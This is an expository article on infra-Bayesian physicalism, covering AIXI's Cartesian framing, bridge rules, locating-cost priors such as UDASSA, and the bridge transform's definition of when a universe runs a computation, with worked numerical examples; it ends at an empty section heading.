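# The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism and the cost of locating an observer

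## Why does a description of the universe leave out where the observer is?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can form beliefs about a universe that contains the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed it in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Infra-Bayesianism* page dates the post to 30 November 2021. They built it on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that they began publishing there in August 2020.

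A description of a universe's laws and complete state covers everything in it but doesn't mark which part is the observer. An agent that learns from its senses needs that information, because its only evidence is what reaches its own camera or eyes. One remedy is to add the observer's location to the description, which makes it longer. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead uses an operation called the bridge transform, which determines which computations a hypothetical universe runs, so that the agent can look for its own program among them. Both remedies start from an older model of an ideal agent that stands outside its world.

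### An agent on the outside

That model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes it as working in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The reward might be +1 for winning a game of chess and 0 at nearly all other times. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. The agent and the environment interact only through these actions, observations and rewards.

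An agent modeled as separate from its environment is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division of mind from body. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. Events in the game can change what the player decides to do, but not the process that makes those decisions.

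AIXI does not know its environment in advance, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. AIXI averages over these programs, taking their starting weights from the Solomonoff prior, which favors short programs. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has a small description length because a short program can print it, while a program for a typical random string of the same length has to list it bit by bit.

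A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and a program twenty bits longer has about a millionth of that weight. The prior probability of a sequence of data is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with that sequence, and the shortest such program dominates the sum.

Evidence can overturn these starting weights. Suppose a 13-bit hypothesis predicts every observed bit with certainty, while a 10-bit rival gives each bit even odds. The rival's relative weight halves with each observed bit, so after three bits the two have equal weight. Description lengths also depend on the programming language, but changing the language shifts each length by at most a fixed constant, which matters less as data accumulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the choice of language may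 still matter in practice.

Genewein and colleagues call AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it remains the standard of comparison because it turns a preference for simple explanations into a definite rule. The difficulty over the observer's location appears when we ask what a simple explanation of camera images would look like.

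### The missing bridge

Imagine a universe made of a long row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that determines each cell's next color from the colors of its neighbors. A short program can compute the whole history from the rule and a simple starting row. In that history, one pattern of cells works as a robot with a four-pixel camera, and a distant pattern works as a second such robot. At some moment, the first robot's camera registers black, white, white, black, while the second's registers four whites. The same rule and starting row produced both images, so predicting "the next image" also requires specifying which robot is meant.

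That further piece is a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that translates physical states into the agent's observations and its actions into physical changes. For observations, it has to state which cells to read, at which time steps and in what order, and how to turn their colors into pixel values. An environment program in AIXI also takes an action as input, but the rule for the cells has no place for one, because the row before already determines the colors of the cells in the robot's motor. So the hypothesis also needs an instruction that takes an action from outside the universe and writes it into the motor cells.

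Actual physics has the same gap. Kosoy explained it to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, using the example of how physicists apply Occam's razor. Quantum field theory may be simple and elegant, but it describes fields and particles, not what a person's eyes will register when the head turns by two degrees. For a Cartesian agent, then, the laws of physics form a hypothesis only when combined with a bridge rule, and Kosoy called the translation from fields to a camera "something extremely complex". The agent may well learn a good bridge rule from experience, but each bit needed to write the rule down lowers the prior weight of the whole hypothesis.

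Naturalized induction is the search for a way to form beliefs without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. The fixed boundary creates a need for bridge rules. It is also permanent in the model, although in reality somebody builds the agent after other things already exist, and later events may modify or destroy it.

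Several researchers have tried to move AIXI inside its world, but their partial repairs leave much of the problem unsolved. AIXI is uncomputable, so a class of computable environments cannot include one that contains AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this also excludes environments in which another agent runs AIXI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute enlarged the class to include environments computed by hypothetical machines with access to a special oracle, which puts the agent and its environments at the same level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter examine a simpler repair, in which the agent treats its own actions as more data to predict. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even an environment that just returns each action as the reward. They leave open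 whether the agent would ever choose such actions by itself.

Both repairs let the agent reason about things like itself, but their hypotheses still predict a stream of actions and observations, so a physical theory can serve as a hypothesis only with a bridge rule attached. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and modeled the agent as a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that so few assumptions make a useful theory of intelligence, and they set infra-Bayesian physicalism aside as one of the "more extreme departures" from AIXI. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the universe from no one's point of view, and the agent then has to find where in that universe its own source code is running.

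### Knowing half of a sequence

An agent inside its universe will know some things about it and nothing about others. For example, an agent watching an endless sequence of bits might know that the even-numbered bits are all 0 but know nothing about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian agent, whose beliefs are a single probability distribution, still has to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. The obvious choice is to treat them as tosses of a fair coin.

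Kosoy told Filan that this choice can also ruin the agent's beliefs about the even bits. For example, hypothesis A says that every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is a fair coin toss. Hypothesis B says that each even bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. In fact, all the even bits are 0 and all the odd bits are 1. A gives each pair of bits a probability of 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, and B gives it 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Each pair therefore raises the odds of B over A by 8 percent, and a hundred pairs raise them by a factor of about 2,200. The agent now expects 40 percent of the even bits to be 1, although every even bit so far has been 0, as A predicted.

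A third hypothesis, with even bits 0 and odd bits 1, would solve this agent's problem. But adding hypotheses until one fits doesn't work in general, because the agent is smaller than its world. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses to learn, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole, as Kosoy concluded in an earlier interview with Filan. A complete model of the world would have to compute the agent along with everything else. Kosoy said the agent "is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A perfect self-model would also be paradoxical, because an agent that could read a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite.

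Learning theorists call a setting realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, and non-realizable if none does. In realizable settings, a Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth along the course of action it actually follows. This guarantee doesn't hold in non-realizable settings. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed unknown bias, while the true sequence runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not come up at all during the next, longer run, and it never settles on a usable approximation.

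A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning does not always require the ability to simulate. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a quantity computed from a network is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and under another, it is the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose the network can tell them apart by asking about a single network in which every point is connected to every other. Another commenter accepted the example but thought such cases contrived. For the argument to fail in practice, someone would have to specify a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the real universe, which seems very unlikely. The case for infra-Bayesianism needs only the practical claim that no such set is available,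 not a theorem that nothing can ever identify a process more complex than itself.

### Beliefs without weights

Infra-Bayesianism leaves the odd bits open. A hypothesis becomes the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are 0 with certainty, whatever they imply about the odd bits. Some of these distributions may be far too complex for the agent to compute, but it doesn't need to compute each one because the property they share is simple. The agent assigns no weights to the distributions in the set. This kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished unmeasurable uncertainty from calculable risk in 1921.

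Averaging over the set would defeat its purpose, because the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd bits. The agent can still assign ordinary prior probabilities to several such hypotheses, for example that the even bits are all 0 or that they are all 1.

Without weights on the distributions inside a hypothesis, there is no single expected loss to minimize. The agent instead computes each option's expected loss under the least favorable distribution in the set and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa (the forum names of Appel and Kosoy) use the name Murphy for whatever selects the worst case.

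For example, an agent might have to decide where to hold a fair, knowing only that the probability of rain is between 0.30 and 0.45, an interval Kosoy used as an illustration. If the fair is outdoors, the loss is 1 if it rains and 0 if it is dry. If it is indoors, the loss is 0 if it rains and 0.7 if it is dry, because visitors stay away. If the agent rents a tent, the loss is 0.4 in any weather.

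| Option | Expected loss, rain at 0.30 | Expected loss, rain at 0.45 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Indoors | 0.49 | 0.385 | 0.49 |
| Tent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The agent rents the tent. A Bayesian who took the midpoint of the interval, 0.375, would hold the fair outdoors for an expected loss of 0.375. The worst-case rule guarantees an expected loss of no more than 0.40, but only if the true probability lies in the interval. This caution can lead to a larger loss than necessary. If the true probability is 0.30, the agent's expected loss is 0.40, when it could have been 0.30.

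Caution helps more clearly against an opponent who can predict the agent. In another of Gelb's examples, such an opponent has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the agent only one of them. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who treats the choice of question as irrelevant sees a favorable bet. But the Bayesian would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the opponent can ask one that the Bayesian gets wrong. The expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set includes this way of choosing questions declines to bet and loses nothing.

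Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs a slightly more general object than a set of probability distributions. A contribution assigns outcomes non-negative weights that sum to at most one. In the weather example, 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry is a probability distribution, and therefore also a contribution, while 0.3 and 0.5 is a contribution with 0.2 missing. An ultracontribution is a non-empty, closed and convex set of contributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" that it includes every mixture of its members. For each member, the set must also contain every smaller contribution, meaning every one whose weights are nowhere larger than that member's. The more recent *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses the name "supracontribution" for the same thing.

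If Θ is an ultracontribution and L a loss that is never negative, the worst-case expected loss is

Θ(L) = max over all θ in Θ of the sum of θ(x) · L(x) over all outcomes x,

and the agent chooses the course of action that makes this number smallest. Adding the smaller contributions to the set of weather forecasts leaves every figure in the table's last column as it was, because taking weight away from an outcome can only lower an expected loss, and the maximum ignores lower values.

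*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* interprets the missing weight as the probability of a logical contradiction and applies it to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction. If it plans to take both boxes, the case in which the predictor foresaw one box is contradictory, so all of that case's weight disappears and it adds no loss. In the remaining case, the predictor foresaw two boxes and the agent leaves with $1,000. If the agent plans to take one box, the only remaining case pays $1 million. The worst-case rule therefore recommends taking one box, without any assumption that the choice causes the money to be there.

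Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first proof of concept for a learning agent that uses this kind of infra-Bayesian belief. The agent took one box in Newcomb's problem. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it also had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best obtainable reward) than classical learning agents. The tests covered decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, which are much simpler than the problem of an agent locating itself in a physical universe.

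## How does a prior charge an observer for its location?

The other remedy for the missing observer keeps the preference for short programs and uses ordinary probabilities instead of sets of distributions. It adds code to the hypothesis to specify the observer's location. The locating cost is the number of bits needed to pick out an observer, or its data stream, inside a described universe. A locating-cost prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each of these bits. AIXI already has such a prior, because its physical hypotheses have to include a bridge rule.

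### Three parts of a program

Such a program has three parts. If the laws of physics take L bits, the initial conditions I bits and the bridge rule B bits, the program's weight is

2^−(L + I + B).

When two programs compute the same universe but read different cameras in it, L and I cancel, and only the difference in B affects their relative weight. The sum is an upper limit on the description length, because the shortest program might share code between the parts, for example by using one geometry routine in both the laws and the bridge rule.

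In a very small world, specifying the bridge rule can take very few bits. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that lives on a board of black, white and gray tiles but experiences only cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai's field of vision has four quadrants, one for each direction. One of Cai's hypotheses is that black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta, and that Cai is the middle tile of a three-by-three board. There are 6 ways to pair tile colors with experiences, 24 ways to match quadrants with directions and 9 places for Cai to be. Choosing one of these 1,296 combinations takes a little over 10 bits, plus the code that applies the choice.

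In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger warned that if designers treated bridge rules as a separate kind of hypothesis, they might set the wrong complexity penalty for one kind relative to the other, or build in a framework that fails once the agent's senses run on new hardware. He still doubted that an agent could do without bridge rules. If Cai had perceptions and a model of the world but nothing to connect them, it would collect data but never use it to update its beliefs. A locating-cost prior deals with the first worry by measuring physics and bridge rules in the same unit, bits of code. As for the second, the prior allows a rule that switches to a new decoder when someone replaces the camera, but penalizes it more than a rule with one decoder because it is longer.

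The agent that Wyeth and Hutter examined, which predicts its own actions along with its observations, needs a slightly different bridge rule. The program can let physics determine the motor's state and read the action from it, instead of writing the action into the motor from outside. But it still has to find both the motor and the camera and translate their states.

### One camera in a large universe

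For a world like ours, the bridge rule needs a pointer to the device and a decoder that turns physical states into pixels. This example assumes a universe with the size and age of the observable one and deterministic laws that produce a single history. Its volume is about 4 × 10^80 cubic meters, or 4 × 10^98 cubes one micrometer across. Specifying one cube takes 328 bits. Specifying one microsecond out of 13.8 billion years takes another 79 bits, and specifying the camera chip's orientation with three angles, each with 1,024 steps, takes 30. The pointer is therefore 437 bits long. The other figures in the table are assumptions.

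| Part of the program | Bits |
|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 8,000 |
| Initial conditions | 1,000 |
| Pointer to the camera chip | 437 |
| Decoder from physical states to pixels | 12,000 |
| Total | 21,437 |

The pointer is short because the length of an address grows with the logarithm of the number of places. In a universe with a trillion times the volume, the address would be only 40 bits longer. Most of the bridge rule is the decoder, which has to define "electric charge in this part of the chip" in terms of the fundamental fields, convert the charge into a brightness value, and repeat this at the right intervals. It also has to follow the chip, which moves with the Earth around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second. A complete rule would also specify which physical states produce no data, such as a crushed camera.

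The decoder would be much longer if the camera's pixels were not arranged regularly. Listing the positions of a million randomly placed pixels at 20 bits each would take 20 million bits. For a rectangular grid, the program needs only a corner, the spacing and the number of rows and columns.

In this example, the bridge rule lowers the weight of the hypothesis by a factor of 2^12,437. The hypothesis still has more weight than the alternatives, because they are even longer. One image from the camera, at 8 bits per pixel, contains 8 million bits. Even if compression shortened it a hundredfold, a program that stored the image would need 80,000 bits, nearly four times as many as the whole physical hypothesis, and it would predict nothing about the next image. This comparison does not show how much the extra bits slow down learning.

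### Weighing moments of experience

Philosophers and programmers reached the same prior by asking how likely one is to be a particular observer. Participants on a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist noticed that very short programs can produce every mind. A program of about 100 bits that counts upward in binary will eventually print a number that encodes every state of a particular human brain from birth to death. If only the length of the program mattered, this counter would be an excellent explanation of anyone's life.

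Hal Finney (1999), in *Information content of the brain*, applied Wei Dai's answer, which is to add the length of the program that locates the brain in the output. Finney estimated that the number encoding the brain's life is about 10^39 bits long and that pointing to it in the counter's output takes about as many bits, so counting saves nothing over writing the number out.

*possibilities for I and Q* (Dai, 1998) compares several ways to assign probabilities to observers. One gives each observer the full weight of its world, which favors crowded worlds so strongly that, as Dai noted, simple counting programs would dominate everything. Another divides the world's weight equally among its observers. If a world has a weight of 1/1,024 and contains 1,024 observers, each gets 2^−20, but this method fails if the number of observers is infinite. A third encodes each observer's momentary state as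 a string of bits and weights it by the universal prior (another name for the Solomonoff prior). If the shortest description of each observer in the same example is a 10-bit description of the world plus a 10-bit pointer to the observer, each again has a weight of 2^−20.

If there are infinitely many observers, their pointers cannot all be short. As long as no pointer is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one, even for infinitely many pointers. The prior can therefore handle an infinite universe without an arbitrary limit on which part of it counts.

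This proposal became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". It assigns a weight to each observer-moment, a stretch of experience too short to contain a noticeable change. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* gives this weight as roughly 2^−K, where K is the description length of the string that encodes the observer-moment. Under the self-selection assumption, you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, each with probability proportional to its weight.

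The definition does not refer to a universe. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) strongly suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe in which observers evolve and another that selects an observer for output. This is plausible for the same reason as in the camera example, but it remains a conjecture because no algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary string.

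Paul Christiano reached the same idea independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) and then credited Dai. UDASSA applies the simplicity prior directly to an observer's experiences. Christiano contrasted this with the more usual procedure of choosing a universe by its simplicity and then counting the beings in it who share those experiences.

### Estimates of the cost

Finney's 1999 message contains the most detailed published estimate of how many bits it takes to locate an observer. He thought the laws of physics could fit in a few megabytes or even kilobytes, and that the initial conditions were simple because matter was spread almost evenly after the Big Bang. A complete program for a quantum universe in which every outcome occurs in some branch would take perhaps 10^7 bits. He proposed finding a brain in that universe with a search program that contains a template of a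 generic brain.

Finney borrowed two figures for the template's size from Ralph Merkle: 10^13 bits to store the synapses of the cerebral cortex, and 2 × 10^27 bits to record every molecule, at 50 bits for each of 4 × 10^25 molecules. He called the gap "embarrassingly large". He compared the template method with the counter and with simulating only a brain, fed a recording of everything it senses. He estimated that recording at 5 × 10^8 bits per second for 70 years, or about 10^18 bits.

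| Method | Bits to generate the mind | Bits to locate it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count through all numbers | 10^2 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| Simulate one brain with recorded input | 10^18 to 2 × 10^27 | almost none | 10^18 to 2 × 10^27 |
| Simulate all quantum branches and search for a brain | 10^7 | 10^13 to 2 × 10^27 | 10^13 to 2 × 10^27 |

At the low estimate, the description of a lawful universe is about 100,000 times shorter than that of a brain with recorded input. At the high estimate, the two descriptions are the same length, and the prior no longer clearly favors a real world over a recording. Finney considered the high estimate far too conservative, since a simulation could probably ignore most molecular detail.

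His range is many orders of magnitude above the 437-bit pointer in the camera example, mainly because a template is longer than an address. In a universe with a single history, coordinates are enough to locate an object. With quantum branches, the same coordinates lead to a different object in each branch, and if 10^100 events each split the world in two, listing all their outcomes would take 10^100 bits. Specifying a pattern to search for then takes far fewer bits. The number of bits needed to locate an observer is the length of the shortest method that works, so each of these figures is at best an upper limit on it.

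Kosoy and Appel argued in 2021, without giving a figure, that the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. They also thought it takes few bits compared with a full specification of the universe's state. This is compatible with Finney's view that the initial conditions take few bits, because Finney was counting a smooth early universe and letting every quantum outcome occur, while a hypothesis that has to describe one detailed present state needs vastly more information. Their comparison with the laws is a judgment, since nobody can compute either length, but it is believable because physicists can write their best theories on a few pages and nobody has written a complete translation from quantum fields to pixels.

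### What the bits buy

At least in principle, a locating-cost prior gives a definite answer to the question "which observer am I?" Two copies of a person with pointers of equal length get equal weight, so together they get twice the weight of one. Dai regarded such weights more as explanations than as predictions. In a message quoted in a January 1999 mailing-list reply, he compared them to the odds in a card game. Once you have seen your hand, the odds no longer help you play it, but they help explain why you were likely to get it.

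However, this weighting can give strange results. *UDASSA*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that two people on Earth may take different numbers of bits to locate. If one is closer to a natural starting point for coordinates and has a pointer 20 bits shorter, that person has about a million times the weight of the other, although neither feels more real. A person beside a black hole, or under a giant arrow, might also have a shorter pointer and therefore more weight.

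Changing the programming language can reverse such differences. More data doesn't make the choice of language matter less here, although it does in ordinary prediction. Two observers with identical experiences have identical data, so no amount of evidence will change the initial ratio of their probabilities. Hypotheses can be compared in bits only after someone has chosen a language.

Dai eventually abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole plan of action without first assigning probabilities to being one observer or another. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he called UDASSA flawed but a useful stepping stone. He worried, among other things, that an AI built on it could never accept that something uncomputable exists, whatever the evidence.

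Its most distinctive advantage is that it needs no definition of what it means for a physical system to run a computation. In *The implementation problem*, Jacques Mallah (1999) quotes Dai as leaning toward basing consciousness on information because nobody had a formal definition of "instantiating" a computation. Mallah replied that this only moved the problem, since nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information either.

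The locating cost offers a way around Mallah's objection. It allows any translation from physical states to information, but gives less weight to those that need longer programs. In *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), Finney considered a vat of water the size of a brain. You could always select a few of its billions of molecular collisions that match the firing of a person's neurons. But the program that selected them would probably have to contain a full simulation of those neurons, making it much longer than the program needed to decode a real brain, so the water would contribute almost nothing to that person's weight.

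The wiki page also discusses a harder case, a brain simulation that runs entirely on encrypted data while the only key is in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. A UDASSA decoder can include a pointer to the distant key, so the simulated mind keeps a substantial weight. The decoder might not need the pointer, because description length ignores running time and a short program could try every possible key if it could recognize the right one.

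Finney concluded that, on this approach, "is this system conscious?" has no yes-or-no answer. One can only ask how much the system contributes to a given mind, and that contribution halves with each additional bit needed to locate the mind in the system.

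## How does the bridge transform decide which computations a universe runs?

Unlike UDASSA, infra-Bayesian physicalism needs to define what it means for a physical system to run a computation. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

For example, a program might count the primes below a billion and output 1 if the count is even and 0 if it is odd. An engineer connects the computer to a lamp that lights up when the output is 1. If the count were odd, the lamp would stay dark, so a universe with this lamp runs the program. A universe containing only a rock gives no sign of running it, because the rock would look the same whether the count were even or odd.

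There are 50,847,534 such primes, so a world with an odd count is mathematically impossible. But an agent that hasn't counted them can't rule out either answer, and it can still work out what the world would look like under each. The bridge transform compares these two pictures of the world. Kosoy told Filan that if the pictures have nothing in common, the universe certainly runs the program, and if they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines a probability.

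### Beliefs about programs and physics

A computational universe, γ, assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. With ten programs that each output one bit, Γ has 2^10 = 1,024 members, only one of which is correct for all ten programs. Some programs run forever and never output anything. When Filan asked about these, Kosoy answered that γ can assign them an output anyway, because no physical event will ever provide evidence about that output.

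Φ is the set of physical states that a hypothesis allows. A state can describe the whole history of a universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one might use quantum fields and another a grid of black and white cells. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 post assumes that Γ and Φ are finite.

A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is an ultracontribution on pairs (γ, x), where x is a physical state, so it can express a connection between programs and physics. For example, someone who starts a program on a computer may not know its output, or which number will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will match. The hypothesis must already include such a connection, because the bridge transform can't supply one.

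The transform adds the manifest facts, α, which is the set of computational universes compatible with what the physical world records. If every γ in α assigns the prime-counting program the output 1, the physical record fixes the output, and the program is realized. If α contains some computational universes with output 0 and others with output 1, the record doesn't fix the output. A smaller α therefore means the world records more. The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is an ultracontribution on triples (γ, α, x).

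### The definition

Definition 1.1 in the 2021 post specifies which contributions belong to Br(Θ). A contribution θ on triples is a member if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Consistency: θ gives weight to (γ, α, x) only if γ is in α.
2. Remapping: for every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where

θₛ(γ′, x) = the sum of θ(γ, α, x) over all γ with s(γ) = γ′ and all α that contain γ′.

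The consistency condition excludes contradictions. If the world records that a program's output was 1, its output can't be 0.

The remapping condition tests whether the world fails to distinguish between the members of α. The function s replaces each computational universe with another one, or with itself, and leaves the physical state and its record unchanged. Calculating θₛ means moving the weight at each triple (γ, α, x) to (s(γ), α, x), deleting it if s(γ) is outside α, and then dropping α from the description. The original hypothesis must already allow the result. If the record is compatible with both γ and γ′, replacing γ with γ′ should produce another situation that the hypothesis allows.

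Deleting the weight outside α is essential because a replacement that contradicts the record doesn't test whether α is correct. The deleted weight doesn't go to any other triple, so the result can have a total weight below one, which is allowed for a contribution but not for a probability distribution.

One of the functions leaves every γ unchanged and deletes nothing, so θ with α dropped must belong to Θ. Conversely, every member of Θ extends to a member of Br(Θ) if α contains only γ. Replacing γ then only deletes weight, and the result stays in Θ because Θ contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. Dropping α from Br(Θ) therefore gives back exactly Θ, so the transform adds beliefs about manifest facts without changing the agent's beliefs about programs or physics.

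### One program and one lamp

The smallest interesting example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is off or on. Γ is {0, 1}, and α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The program is realized if α is {0} or {1}. There are four functions s: one changes nothing, one swaps the outputs, one sends both to 0 and one sends both to 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

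If the lamp copies the output, Θ consists of all contributions on the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). For the program to be unrealized while the lamp is off, some member of Br(Θ) would need weight on (0, {0, 1}, off). But the function that sends both outputs to 1 would move that weight to (1, off), a pair that Θ excludes. The function that sends both outputs to 0 rules out {0, 1} in the same way when the lamp is on. This leaves only {0} and {1}, so the program is realized.

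Now suppose someone cuts the wire, so that the lamp is on with probability 0.5 whatever the program outputs. One member of Br(Θ) has weight 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}, off) and 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}, on). Changing the output to 1 gives weight 0.5 on each of (1, off) and (1, on), a distribution that Θ also contains. The program may therefore be unrealized. But the definition also allows the same weights with α = {0} instead of {0, 1}, because changing the output then only deletes them.

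So the transform leaves open whether a universe with a cut wire runs the program, because some detail too small to appear in Φ might still record the output. The same reasoning applies to Finney's vat of water. If its molecules would collide in the same way whatever a person's neurons computed, the water is no reason to believe that the universe runs that person's mind, but it doesn't rule that out. This one-sidedness restricts what the agent can value, and the 2025 version of the transform removes it.

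In between is a lamp that depends on the output only to some extent:

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| On | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The total of the last column, 0.7, is the overlap of the two distributions. Their total variation distance is one minus the overlap, or 0.3. This is also the largest difference between their probabilities for any event.

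To find how often the program can be unrealized, assume the output is 0, so the lamp is off with weight 0.7 and on with weight 0.3. At most 0.4 of the "off" weight can have α = {0, 1}, because changing the output to 1 moves that weight to (1, off), where Θ allows no more than 0.4. The other 0.3 must have α = {0}, so that the change deletes it. All of the "on" weight can have α = {0, 1}, because Θ allows up to 0.6 on (1, on). The total weight with α = {0, 1} is therefore at most 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

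*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that this limit holds for every member of Br(Θ), including those that give weight to both outputs. For each lamp state, the proof sends every γ to whichever output makes that state less likely. The program is therefore realized with probability at least 0.3 in any member whose weights sum to one. In general, the highest probability of a one-bit program being unrealized is one minus the total variation distance (Proposition 2.6 of the 2021 post).

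This 0.3 can be the actual probability that a machine runs the program. Suppose that with probability 0.7, the machine doesn't run the program, and in that case it turns the lamp off with probability 4/7 and on with probability 3/7. Otherwise, it runs the program and turns the lamp off if the output is 0 and on if it is 1. The lamp is then off with probability 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the program's output is 0, and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 if it is 1, as in the table. Kosoy and Appel prove that any machine of this kind that produces these two distributions must run the program with probability at least 0.3.

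The transform sets no corresponding upper limit below 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to an agent that makes quantum measurements, to work out which sequences of observations some copy of the agent sees. The highest probability that a copy sees a given sequence is always 1, because a more detailed model of the world could always include another copy. The informative quantity is the highest probability that no copy sees it.

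### Why a single distribution fails

In these examples, the agent did not assign a probability to the program's output, but a Bayesian would, perhaps by treating the parity of the number of primes as a fair coin toss. If the lamp's wire is cut, the lamp's state is a second, independent coin toss, and each of the four combinations of output and lamp state has probability 0.25. The corresponding Θ contains this distribution and every smaller contribution.

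α can't be {0, 1} throughout, even though the lamp doesn't depend on the program. The function that sends both outputs to 0 moves the 0.25 at output 1 with the lamp off to output 0 with the lamp off, which already has 0.25. The total of 0.5 is twice what Θ allows for that pair, so the remapping condition fails.

The same thing happens with any number of programs and any single distribution. If a member of Br(Θ) has weights that sum to one, then with α dropped it can't exceed the distribution anywhere. Both total one, so they must be equal, and every pair (γ, x) has the maximum weight Θ allows. If α also contained some other γ′, sending everything to γ′ would raise the weight of (γ′, x) above that maximum. So α can contain only γ, and every program counts as realized, even in a universe that contains only a rock.

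Members with missing weight can still put weight on α = {0, 1}, but the amount of that weight no longer measures anything about physics. With the wire cut, it is at most 0.5 for an agent that considers both outputs equally likely, and at most 0.1 for one that is 90 percent sure of the output. Under Knightian uncertainty, it can be 1, regardless of the agent's hunch about prime numbers.

The difference comes from how the theory handles the counterfactual in which the output is 0. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent keeps only the contributions that give zero probability to the other output. If Θ expresses complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, some of the remaining contributions have a total weight of one and fully describe the world in which the output is 0. If Θ comes from a single distribution, the remaining contributions have at most the weight that the distribution gave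 to output 0.

A Bayesian could instead compare the lamp's conditional probabilities given each output. These are equal when the wire is cut, so the comparison would give the right answer. The argument shows that Definition 1.1 doesn't work with a single distribution, but another definition based on ordinary probability might.

Certainty causes a similar problem within infra-Bayesianism. If Θ gives no weight to γ together with a physical state x, then α can't contain γ when the state is x. This works well for a lamp that copies a program's output, but it also means that under a hypothesis that allows only one output, the program counts as running in every state. If the agent has proved that the number of primes below a billion is even, a universe containing only a rock counts as running the program that computes this parity.

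This seems to make whether a program runs depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest in reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, its memory is a physical record of that fact. A second agent must then agree that the fact is manifest if it knows that the first agent is rational and will learn the fact. This answer works only for universes that contain an agent with the relevant knowledge, and Kosoy and Appel leave a formal theory of such agreement to later work.

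### Facts about several programs at once

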